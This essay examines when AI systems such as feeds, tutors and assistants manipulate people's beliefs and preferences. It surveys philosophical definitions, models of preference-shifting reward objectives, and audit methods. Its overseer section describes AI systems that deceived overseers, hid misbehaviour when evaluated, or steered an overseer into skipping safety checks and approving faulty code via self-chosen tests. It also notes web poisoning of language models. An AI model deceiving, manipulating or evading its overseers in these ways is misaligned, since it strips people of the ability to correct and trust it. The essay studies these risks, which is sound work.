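People who think manipulation requires conscious intent would deny that Joan, in the philosopher Kate Manne's example, is manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several ways to treat AI systems, which may lack such intent. One could drop the requirement for intent, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. Carroll and colleagues point out a problem with dropping intent entirely. A system that is still trying things at random might once, by accident, do something covert, harmful and well rewarded, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation.

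The Tonya case matters for health and education software because a good aim doesn't justify every method. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that a system meant to improve someone's health or learning can still manipulate them, for example by bypassing their reasoning or consent.

The four features are therefore best treated as evidence of manipulation, and a system that showed all of them would be very hard to defend. Of the four, incentives are the most useful for prevention. Carroll and colleagues expect them to cause much of the manipulation that AI systems learn, and a developer can change them before philosophers agree on a definition.

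### Where persuasion ends

The definition in the International AI Safety Report depends on people's full awareness or consent, which leaves Janice's case unsettled, because she was aware of the guilt trip but hadn't agreed to it. Other recent work on AI defines manipulation differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as a kind of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The word "deliberately" would exclude the exhausting cancellation page that the testing software selected, unless software without a mind can have a kind of intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats manipulation mainly as exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgements, often covertly. This definition leaves room for open guilt trips, since it doesn't require manipulation to be covert.

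A single message can combine rational persuasion with manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for both, and for acts that combine them. A chatbot might give someone sound evidence for quitting smoking and then add that their children will never forgive them if they keep smoking. Labelling the whole message as one or the other would obscure which part is manipulative.

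Cases where the evidence is true are harder. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to stop another person from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The problem is how the evidence was selected, as it was for the student who saw two badly chosen examples. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, but people can't scrutinise evidence they haven't seen. Requiring speakers to disclose how they chose their evidence would help the passenger, but it wouldn't have helped Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who already knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation.

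These definitions are also easiest to apply to a single attempt to change one belief or decision. But a feed or tutor can influence someone for years and may change how they judge later evidence. Suppose a chatbot gives its user one honest argument a day, and after a year the user dismisses anything from another source. Each argument might count as rational persuasion, even though the year as a whole looks more like indoctrination. Because the user now judges arguments differently, they might disagree with their earlier self about whether the chatbot persuaded or manipulated them.

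## Can the learner's own preferences settle the matter?

A simpler test of influence would be to ask the people it changed. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test like this for public policy, in which a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) considers people's own judgements a good, if imperfect, guide to their welfare, but accepts that the test is ambiguous because people could judge before the nudge or after it.

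When influence changes what someone wants, it matters whether we go by their earlier or later preferences. In their 2024 work on influenceable preferences, Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order her some. The assistant can't follow both instructions. If its training rewards satisfying her later preferences, it might also learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy once she stops worrying.

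Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts. In the table, R_θ(step t) is again the value of step t to someone in cognitive state θ, and θH is the person's final state.

| Objective | What the system looks for | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest sum of R_θt(step t) | The person living through each moment should judge it |
| Final reward | Highest sum of R_θH(step t) | People judge best in hindsight |
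| Initial reward | Highest sum of R_θ0(step t) | The system gains nothing by changing the judge |
| Natural-shift reward | Highest sum of R_θ(step t), averaged over the states θ the person might have been in at step t without the system | People can change, but only as they would have anyway |
| Constrained reward | Highest sum of R_θt(step t) among policies that leave the person's natural development unchanged | It rules out influence |
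| Myopic reward | Highest R_θt(step t), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change it |
| Privileged reward | Highest sum of R_θ\*(step t) for one chosen state θ\* | Some states of mind judge better than others |
| Unambiguous desirability | A policy whose sum of R_θ(step t) is at least as high as under inaction, for every θ | No version of the person loses because the system exists |

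### Asking afterwards, or at every moment

Someone who has finished a course knows more about it than someone about to start, which is a good reason to trust hindsight. But people may approve of an influence afterwards only because it changed what they value. Pettigrew (2022) discusses this worry about nudges in *Nudging for changing selves*, and Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul had raised it earlier about experiences that change a person's values.

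Final reward makes such approval easy to get. Under real-time reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist took three steps to become worthwhile. Under final reward it takes one, because the converted Bob looks back and values even the first video at 100. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because a person rates each reply after reading it. A reply that wins the rater over by flattery or by hiding information gets a good rating.

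Real-time reward counts the preferences of every version of the person, but maximizing it can still lead to an outcome that every version rejects. Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example, which could describe a user whose ratings rise by 20 after a chatbot flatters her. In her ordinary mood, she rates a straight answer 5 and a flattering one 0. In her flattered mood, she rates them 25 and 20. She prefers the straight answer by 5 points in either mood. Ten straight answers earn 50, but nine flattering answers followed by a straight one earn 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system flatters her because its objective adds up ratings from both moods as though they were on the same scale.

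### The reluctant poet

Asking beforehand seems safer, because the system can't change an answer already given. Carroll and colleagues test this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would dislike it.

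Suppose Derek's initial preferences value each step of life as a poet at 10, while the preferences he would have as a poet value it at −10. Both value his present life at 0. If the assistant takes one step to get him started and then keeps him writing for nine, it scores 90 by his initial preferences and −90 by the preferences he has while writing. A system that serves only Derek's initial preferences will therefore change them and then keep him in a life he has come to dislike. The system gains nothing from the change itself, which is a side effect of giving him the life he initially wanted.

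Optimising for a person's initial preferences can also hold them back. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that optimises for those preferences may encourage them, even if Charlie would have come to question them. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, and later had doubts, the best policy by those earlier preferences would be to win him back. Asking him again every month might not help, because if the system had kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would give the same answer.

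Natural-shift reward is meant to allow for change by using the preferences people would have developed without the system. But the system then can't aim to help them improve beyond that, and this reward doesn't help Derek either. Without the system, he would still want to be a poet, so the system makes him one. Constrained reward, the rule that would stop a tutor from teaching, does leave Derek alone.

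A myopic system still serves clickbait, and retraining may make it less short-sighted. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session, and engineers retrain the predictor on data from each new version of the recommender. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough and conditions stay stable, the recommender's choices converge on those of a system that plans ahead.

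Privileged reward treats one state of mind as the authority, such as the one a person would have if they were calm and fully informed. Nobody can question the person in that hypothetical state, so someone has to decide what they would want. Even if the authority is chosen well, the system may not preserve it. A system that took the ambitious Derek as its authority would still turn him into the unhappy Derek.

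| Objective | What happens to Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The system converts him | It leaves him alone |
| Final | It converts him | It makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
| Initial | It leaves him alone | It makes him a poet |
| Natural-shift | It leaves him alone | It makes him a poet |
| Constrained | It leaves him alone | It leaves him alone |
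| Myopic | It leaves him alone | Encouraging him and leaving him alone score the same |
| Privileged | It depends on which Bob is the authority | It depends on which Derek is the authority |
| Unambiguous desirability | It leaves him alone | It leaves him alone |

Final reward gives a particularly perverse result for Derek. In this model, his ambition returns when the encouragement stops, so stopping it just before the end makes him look back with approval on a life he disliked throughout.

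### When every version of a person has a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a standard called unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if the person would value it at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. If several policies pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

This rule does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so an assistant may push Taylor towards either career. The rule doesn't determine which, because Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) finds the same gap in the test for nudges. People who face a life-changing choice might be happy with either option,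 so their later approval can't show which one to recommend. An assistant whose maker also owned a cookery school could always recommend cooking without breaking the rule.

Such agreement is rare. The original Bob objects to conspiracy videos and the unhappy Derek objects to poetry, so in both cases the rule allows only inaction. The rule also gives a veto to people who would exist only through manipulation. If Bob asked for help spotting bad evidence, the assistant would need the approval of Bob the conspiracy theorist, who might never exist unless the system converted him.

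Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only option that passes, developers should reconsider whether to build the system. That is reasonable advice for a feed that could radicalise people, but it would also count against a fitness app for people who dislike exercise.

### One set of numbers, two stories

Carroll and colleagues use such an app to show why a better formula may not be enough. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100. Working out makes her energised, and she then values nudges at 100, even for times when she is tired. If the trainer does nothing, she goes back to being tired. The numbers, choices and transitions are the same as in Bob's case.

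If someone thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no objective calculated only from those numbers, choices and transitions can make it do both. If the system started at random in one of the two situations, its formula would give the same answer either way, so it would be wrong in one of them. In the earlier games, two learners made identical updates but only one benefited, and we could tell which one from their payoffs. Here we know the payoffs to every version of the person, but we still can't tell from them which change is corruption and which is growth.

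One can reject the premise. Carroll and colleagues are themselves unsure about nudging Diana, who may have every right to a quiet evening. Leaving both people alone is a consistent rule, but it would also end a child's piano lessons if the child hated the first one.

Another reply is that the model is incomplete and a fuller one would include whatever distinguishes the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on what the model leaves out, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. The argument therefore rules out a formula that uses only what the model already includes, and it leaves open what to add.

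### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew would also consider how much weight people give to their other selves. Someone facing a choice that will change their values takes a weighted average of what their present and possible future selves value. Diana might give her energised self a large weight, while Bob might give his conspiracy-theorist self almost none, which would distinguish the two cases.

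According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew tests a nudge by asking whether people judge it beneficial both before and after it, taking their other selves into account. This test is less strict than unambiguous desirability, because the tired Diana can dislike a nudge and still approve of it overall.

Carroll and colleagues raise two doubts about the weights. Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about the views of a future conspiracy theorist, in which case it isn't clear what a separate weight would add. The weights may also change as the person does. Suppose Derek always gives his current preferences a weight of 0.6 and the other set a weight of 0.4. Before he starts, nine steps as a poet are worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 90 = 18, so he starts. Once he is a poet, each further step is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so he stops. Then his ambition returns and he starts again. An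 assistant that followed these weighted preferences would keep moving him in and out of poetry.

### Wanting to want something else

People also have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that only this kind of information can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. If Diana wishes she liked exercise, the trainer is helping her become who she wants to be. Bob has no wish to like conspiracy videos, so coming to like them doesn't help him in the same way.

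Ashton and Franklin add that people care about what causes a change. Someone who would happily learn to like mushrooms by cooking them might object to a month of adverts designed to have the same effect. Ashton and Franklin therefore reject the random feed as a standard for safe changes, since it does not reflect which changes users want.

One proposal is that a recommender able to predict a change in a user's preferences should ask for the user's consent before showing the content likely to cause it, much as film ratings warn viewers what to expect. The recommender could also show users the tastes it has inferred, so that someone who had watched a few 1970s musicals could say whether they really liked the genre.

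Such consent is only as reliable as the forecast it is based on. Even in a simulation, the network that forecast preference shifts estimated a gain for the most harmful recommender when the true result was a loss. Accurate forecasts wouldn't settle Derek's case. He already knows that being a poet won't make him happy and wants it anyway, so he would probably consent, but that leaves open how much authority he should have over a later self who has to live with the decision.

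Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could try to change meta-preferences. A feed might first persuade Alice that she should want to be a sports fan, and then turn her into one with her permission. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change them.

### Judging the process

Another approach is to look at how a change in values came about. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), the first in a series of essays on value change, argues that people's values are malleable. Later in the series, Ammann argues that some changes are legitimate and others are not, whatever the person ends up valuing.

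Ammann's examples are three people who come to love jazz:

- Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts.
- Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love jazz.
- Finley gets a stream of jazz videos from a recommender system and becomes obsessed within weeks.

All three may be delighted with their new taste, so asking them afterwards wouldn't reveal the difference. Ammann proposes checking how far the person directed the change and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change passes, Elsa's fails, and Finley's falls somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to love jazz, and the feed may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

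These checks add information that the formal model lacked. They distinguish a trainer that Diana hired and can switch off from a feed that Bob never asked to change him. They also separate whether a change is legitimate from whether it is good. If Derek asked for encouragement and could stop at any time, his becoming a poet would be legitimate even though it made him unhappy.

Being able to stop offers little protection once a learner no longer wants to. Bob the conspiracy theorist can close the app whenever he likes, but the videos have removed his wish to. The chance to stop is therefore most useful early on, which is a reason to prefer gradual changes with time to reflect. Yet some good changes, such as becoming a parent, can't be reversed halfway. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and accepts that it would sometimes block good changes. For example, it would normally forbid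 pressing a button that made everyone peaceful.

### A system that chooses whom to ask

In practice, a system has to learn what people want, and it may be able to influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue a goal while still learning what it is. In its main example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Success is easier for a banker, so the goal of being a banker is worth 10 to the child and that of being a doctor is worth 1.

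Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions a learning process might meet. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control determine the goal, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. It is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change the goal it will learn on average. Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Uninfluenceable | Unriggable |
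|---|---|---|
| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | No | Yes |
| The mother would say banker and the father would say doctor | No | No |

In the last row, a child who knows this can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. Suppose asking her also reduces the reward by 1, whichever goal turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if one relabels its possible goals. The agent's best policy then gives up reward according to every goal it might learn.

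An agent may also avoid asking. In a small simulated grid, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, its training treated doctor and banker as equally likely goals, so it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 with the two goals weighted equally, but −0.1 on the goal its parents would have given.

Making a learning process unriggable isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that is assigned white or black by a coin toss and whose goal should be for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but after a swap the program's goal is to lose its game, which is much easier than winning. An uninfluenceable process would prevent this, and they prove that unriggable and uninfluenceable processes lead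 to the same best behaviour if the range of possible environments is wide enough.

A feed that learns Alice's tastes from her clicks can also change those tastes. It can show her sports clips until she becomes a sports fan, and then learn from her clicks that she likes sports. This resembles the child choosing which parent to ask, except that the feed chooses between different versions of Alice.

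As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest tying the goal to something the system can't affect. If the system is told to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. It can't do this if someone wrote the goal an hour ago, or if the goal is what someone would have written had nobody switched the system on.

The first of these safe versions works like initial reward, and the second is close to natural-shift reward. Both would still make Derek a poet. An uninfluenceable process stops a system from choosing the standard it is judged by, but the system may still change the person while meeting that standard.

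The remedy also conflicts with Ammann's second check, which requires that people can redirect a change while it is under way. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A system that keeps listening to Bob can influence what he tells it, but if it stops listening, it can hold him to preferences he has outgrown. Developers could reduce the risk of influence by letting someone other than the system decide when and how to ask him, though that wouldn't help if the system had already changed his answer.

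## What verdicts do the criteria give on games, feeds and tutors?

Many cases become clearer when we ask whether the steering is covert, whether it works through reasons, and whether the learner benefits by its own standards. For the rest, it helps to ask whether the steering would still work if the learner knew about it, and whether the learner can leave it or undo it.

The disclosure test follows from a common account of persuasion. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people who change their minds through rational persuasion understand how and why they did so, and endorse their new beliefs. A manipulated person feels "played". So we can ask how the learner would react if we told them everything.

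"Everything" includes several kinds of fact. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish facts about the environment, about its effects, and about the person who arranged it. For Alice's feed, these might be that a sports clip comes first, that people who see many sports clips come to like sports, and that the feed puts the clip first for that reason. Alice would learn nothing she couldn't already see from a label that gave only the first fact.

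| Case | Covert? | Works by reasons or evidence? | Does the learner gain by its own lights? | Survives disclosure? | Can the learner leave or undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper that brings about cooperation | Hard to apply to a program | Yes, cooperating really does pay | Yes | Yes | It can relearn but not leave |
| Shaper that exploits | Hard to apply to a program | Misleading: the early rewards don't last | No | No | It can relearn but not leave |
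| Equal-rewards adversary | Yes | True but one-sided evidence | Little effect either way | No | Yes, the session soon ends |
| Robot that improves its operator | Yes, unless it explains itself | Exaggerated evidence | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Engagement-trained feed | Partly | Sometimes | Depends on which self judges | Unclear | Easy to close, hard to undo |
| Feed the user asked to broaden their taste | No | Partly, since familiarity does some of the work | Yes, if they still want it | Yes | Yes, though the taste may last |
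| Tutor that withholds answers | No | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Tutor that flatters | Yes | No, it drops a correction | Comfort, but not the learning they asked for | No | They can leave, but the mistake stays |

The cooperative shaper, the requested feed and the withholding tutor do well on the criteria. In the stag hunt, the shaper could announce that it will always hunt stag, and the learner would still do best by joining it, since that yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. The exploitative shaper and the flattering tutor do badly. A learner that understood the exploitative shaper would defect.

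The flattering tutor's agreement reassures a student only while she thinks the tutor means it. The tutor could hardly tell her, "I agreed with you because you sounded upset," and still reassure her. This weakens the defence that a student who says "please don't tell me I'm wrong" gets what she asked for.

### Cases where the answers conflict

The equal-rewards adversary is covert and misleading, but people lose almost nothing by it. Disclosure would still defeat it. Someone who knew that the adversary put rewards on the option it predicted they would not choose could make every choice by coin toss. They would then pick the target half the time, whatever the adversary did.

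The loss is small because nobody cares which square wins. If the squares were two job applicants with equally good records, the same timing would convince an employer that one was better. The employer might lose little by hiring either, but the rejected applicant would lose the job. If we asked only whether the learner gains, we would overlook the applicant's loss.

The robot that exaggerates its drift also misleads people, but it does so to help them learn something they want to learn. It could tell them that it exaggerates. An operator who knew this could still feel which way the arm drifted, though they would have to work out by how much. If telling operators interferes so little with the teaching, there is little excuse for hiding the method. A robot that could teach only by keeping its method secret would be harder to defend, and we would want to know whether its operators had agreed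 to that kind of training.

The requested feed has the opposite problem, since it is open but doesn't work entirely by reasons. Suppose Alice asks it for help getting into jazz. After ten tracks she may like jazz more simply because it has become familiar. Few people would call this manipulation, because she chose the method as well as the goal, much as Daniel did when he spent weeks listening to jazz. But if the feed's training still rewards only engagement, it may play whatever jazz keeps her listening until two in the morning, which she didn't ask for.

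### What surviving disclosure can mean

The result of the disclosure test also depends on whether we ask if the steering would still work or if the learner would still approve of it. An extortionate steerer, such as the one that cooperated after half of the learner's cooperative moves, could publish its rule in advance. The learner would still do best by cooperating every time, but would resent how much more the steerer earned. Disclosure doesn't protect against threats, because a threat works by being known. In chicken, for example, a driver who commits to going straight needs the other driver to know.

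Research on nudges shows that the results of a disclosure test are hard to interpret. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers told people about a nudge while they were choosing. In most of them, the nudge worked just as well. In one exception, by Gråd and colleagues, a default nudge encouraged people to give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity, and the share who gave fell from 62% to 50% when the researchers disclosed the nudge.

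Several of the studies also checked whether people had understood the disclosure, and often only about half or fewer picked the right answer from a short list. The results therefore may not mean that most people don't mind these nudges. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed that an option was preselected, and fewer than 60% did when a message pointed it out. The message itself can also influence behaviour. In another study, it had a nominally larger effect than the nudge it was supposed to expose.

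A nudge may still work after disclosure because people approve of it, because they misread the notice, or because the notice pushed them further in the same direction. Asking people whether they approve helps, but it matters when they were told about the nudge. Michaelsen reports that in some experiments people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they found out afterwards, while studies where people were told beforehand found no such effect.

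A weaker version of the test requires only that the steerer be willing to defend the policy in public. Thaler and Sunstein apply a test of this kind, the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, to nudges. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that satisfying the principle doesn't necessarily make a nudge acceptable. The principle also does little for the person being steered, because a company's willingness to explain its feed doesn't help Alice notice what the feed is doing.

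### What leaving costs

People can sometimes resist an influence they don't know about. De Marco and Douglas imagine Jacob, who has avoided unhealthy food for years. His employer secretly puts the unhealthy snacks at eye level to sell more of them. Jacob, unaware of this, looks around for something healthier and resists the influence without effort. Klenk's Zaire, by contrast, understands the baby adverts but still can't escape them. Whether an influence is covert is therefore a separate question from whether it is easy to escape.

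Staying on a feed doesn't prove that people are better off with it, though a company can argue that it does because anyone can delete the app. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with college students and real money at stake. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* gives the figures. TikTok users valued their own access at $39 on average when fewer other students on campus were using it. Yet the same users would have paid $24 on average to switch TikTok off for four weeks for everyone on campus, including themselves. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised the average payment to $43.

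These answers are consistent because someone can prefer having TikTok to being the only one without it, and still like it best if nobody had it. Many users want everyone to leave together, but each can only choose to leave alone. Staying is therefore poor evidence that the feed benefits them.

A company can profit from making non-users worse off. Brookings (2026) points out that this can raise demand for a platform, for example through features that divide account holders from everyone else. Similarly, a driver in the game of chicken who commits to going straight gets the other to swerve by making the alternative a crash.

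The students already know they would prefer a campus without TikTok, so more information wouldn't solve their problem. They lack a way to decide together. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, makes a related point about governments. He argues that nudging avoids "alien control", in which some people can impose their will on others, if it is both suitably transparent and under democratic control. A commercial feed could be fully transparent and still not be under democratic control.

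Undoing a change is even harder. People who switched off X's algorithm still followed the accounts it had led them to. A fair exit would have to include a way to unfollow those accounts, and even then the user's changed opinions would remain.

### Can two numbers measure manipulation?

Opponent shaping seems to offer a way to avoid all these judgements. In Advantage Alignment, β sets how heavily a player weighs its influence on the other player, and researchers can also measure how accurately the player estimates the other's advantages. They could increase both β and that accuracy in an experiment and observe what the steerer learns to do. On this argument, researchers can replace the vague fear that an AI will manipulate people with a measure of how far the AI's power to model and influence them exceeds their own.

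The argument is right that power to influence is measurable. In the two-square task, for example, the adversary with the better model of its learner had more influence.

However, neither number measures what the influence does to the learner. In the two games that differed only in the learner's payoffs, the shaper used the same step size (the counterpart of β in LOLA) and had a perfect model of its opponent, yet the learner gained in one game and lost in the other. Dezfouli and colleagues' selfish and fair trustees trained against the same model of human investors, so their models were equally accurate. They treated people differently because their training rewarded different things.

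Low readings wouldn't be reassuring either, because a system can shape another learner without producing high ones. M-FOS and ShapeLLM do so with no β to measure, and Weis and colleagues' agents learned to shape each other through ordinary training. The hand-written rule for the two-square task did about as well as the neural network without a fitted model of anyone.

A third number could measure the learner's gain or loss against a baseline. This would distinguish the two games, but the extortioner would score well for leaving the learner slightly better off. Bob would have no single score, because his gain is positive or negative depending on which version of Bob judges it. The number would also leave out whether the steering was open, which is most of the difference between the feed Alice asked for and the one she didn't.

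In their work on characterizing manipulation, Carroll and colleagues concluded that the field had neither an agreed definition of it nor reliable tools for measuring it. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post about how to build AI that talks to people without trying to manipulate their desires, is more pessimistic. Its author guesses that such concepts have no exact definition that would help with the technical problem. That may go too far for particular features, some of which researchers can already test for, but it seems about right for the hope of measuring manipulation with a single number.

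### Can anyone manipulate a program?

According to the first two rows of the table, covertness is hard to apply to a program. Some philosophers would go further and say that nobody can manipulate a program at all. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes the dominant view, on which manipulation happens only when someone intentionally bypasses or subverts another person's rational capacities. The learner whose whole state is the number p has no such capacities.

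Language models are a harder case, since they at least produce arguments. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, hold that chatbots imitate human language without the moral and rational capacities that respect between people requires. Wilkinson, a professor of ethics at Oxford, asks whether it is wrong to lie to a hospital chatbot in order to move up a waiting list. He doubts that anyone can deceive or wrong a chatbot, because it has no mind or ability to reason. The lie may still be wrong, mainly because it pushes another patient down the list. (People do seem to feel the difference. In an experiment he cites, they cheated three times as often when they reported coin tosses to a machine as when they reported them to a human.)

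*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the target and defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice. On this definition, technology can manipulate people even if it has no intentions. If only beings with interests can suffer injustice, the definition also has the odd result that a program could manipulate a person but not be manipulated by one.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) takes the opposing view and defines belief and intention only in terms of behaviour. Under its definition of deception, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. A weak player could deceive a program in this sense by getting it to act as though the player were strong, even if the program isn't conscious.

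Some evidence suggests that the distinction between reasons and tricks also applies to language models. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade one another. Adding a model's reasoning to its message made the message more persuasive, by 21 percentage points on average. But meaningless padding, or the conclusion repeated several times, could be at least as persuasive as coherent reasoning. A model that changes its answer because a message is long has been persuaded by something other than a reason, whatever we think about its mind. Models that reasoned explicitly were harder to talk into wrong answers on factual questions, so models vary in this weakness, as people do.

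English law has faced a version of this dispute. Under older law on deception, the lie had to work on a mind. *The Fraud Act 2006*, a commentary on the later reform, explains that nobody could deceive a ticket machine because it has no mind, and cites a 2004 case. Under the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) itself, a person can make a false representation to any system or device designed to receive communications, with or without human involvement. Parliament made the offence depend on the dishonest person, without deciding that machines have minds.

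Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate how an influence works from whether it wrongs its target. A program that weighs evidence can be tricked, and "manipulated" is a reasonable word for that. Whether tricking the program wrongs it depends on whether it has interests of its own, and the fact that it can be tricked doesn't show that it does. For the learner with the single number p, "exploited" is enough, because that word requires only that the learner earned less than it could have.

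The people who rely on a program can be wronged in either case. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, uses the term for planting material on the web so that language models will repeat it, and reports that a sanctioned Russian influence operation appeared favourably in the output of five leading models. Users of the targeted models end up with the false beliefs.

### When the learner is a child

Most of the answers in the table assume an adult. In an influential account by Yashar Saghai, which De Marco and Douglas discuss, people can easily resist a nudge if they can notice the pressure and hold back the urge it triggers, and if their circumstances let them do both without much effort. Young children are worse at noticing and at holding back. Jacob's case shows that an adult can sometimes resist without noticing the pressure, but Jacob could rely on years of settled habit. A seven-year-old's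 tastes are still forming, so a child that age mostly can't resist that way either.

Disclosure also helps children less. If about half of adults misread a one-line notice about a default, a child won't follow an explanation of what a feed's training rewards. A company can tell the parents instead, and they can complain or delete the app, but that doesn't help the child notice the influence while it is working.

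Some verdicts therefore change when the learner is a child. An adult can usually guess why a tutor is holding back the answer, but a small child may conclude that the tutor doesn't know it or doesn't like them. Conduct that is open with an adult can therefore confuse a child unless the tutor explains itself. Flattery is also more serious with a child, who has fewer other sources to correct a mistake that the tutor let stand.

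The meaning of "by its own lights" is also less clear for a child. A child who hates the first piano lesson shouldn't have the final say, but an adult's later approval is weak evidence if the steering shaped who that adult became. It may also be impossible to undo the influence, because the child had no settled tastes to go back to. These are reasons to give a child's feed less freedom than a child's tutor, which at least works towards skills the child can later use to question it.

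### When the learner is the overseer

A person who oversees an AI system can also learn from it, forming a view of how far to trust it as they rate its work and decide whether to correct it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes systems that earned reward by merely appearing to their human overseer to have finished a task. It also describes systems that learned to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour, and resumed it afterwards.

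These systems gave their overseers false beliefs, but a system could also change what its overseer wants from it. *Agency engineering* argues that this is why making AI follow human intent isn't enough to protect people's agency. If a system gradually leads its overseer to think a safety check is fussy, she will stop asking for it, and the system will be doing what she wants when it skips the check.

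The table is least reliable here because the overseer is the person who would normally fill it in. She has the best exit of any learner, since she can switch the system off, but she will do so only if she still sees a reason to. If her ratings also feed into training, a shift in her standards affects everyone who uses the next version.

Openness alone won't protect the overseer, for the same reason that it didn't protect Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. An AI that chose the tests for its own code could, like the prosecutor, report every result honestly and still get her to approve many faulty changes. She would know how the AI had chosen the tests, every result would be true, and she could stop at any time, so the steering would pass on covertness, disclosure and exit. Unlike the judge, though, she can choose the tests herself, and if they caught every fault, she would approve only the sound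 changes.

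## How could an auditor measure what an AI does to people's learning?

An overseer whose standards have shifted under an AI's influence will have trouble noticing the shift, so someone else has to check. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a system without relying on its maker's claims, can find out whether the system changed people, by how much, and sometimes how. Deciding whether the change was manipulation requires a separate criterion, because a good physics tutor and a good propagandist should both produce large effects.

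### Switching the system on and off

The most reliable method is to choose at random who uses the system. The groups will then be alike on average, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the system. An auditor should run two experiments of this kind. In a switch-on experiment, half of a set of new users start using the system and half go without. In a switch-off experiment, half of a set of existing users stop and half continue. On X, a switch-off experiment alone would have missed the algorithm's effect on political views.

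Both experiments need a follow-up. If the new users stop after two months and still differ from the comparison group three months later, the system had a lasting effect on them.

Small effects take many people to detect. Suppose an auditor wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level if the effect is real. Each group then needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

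people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 130 |
| 0.12 | 1,090 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |

The first row matches the plan in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which assumed an effect of 0.35 and calculated a need for 130 people per group. The second row uses the size of the shift on X. These figures assume that everyone assigned to the system uses it. If only half do, the average effect halves and the auditor needs four times as many people.

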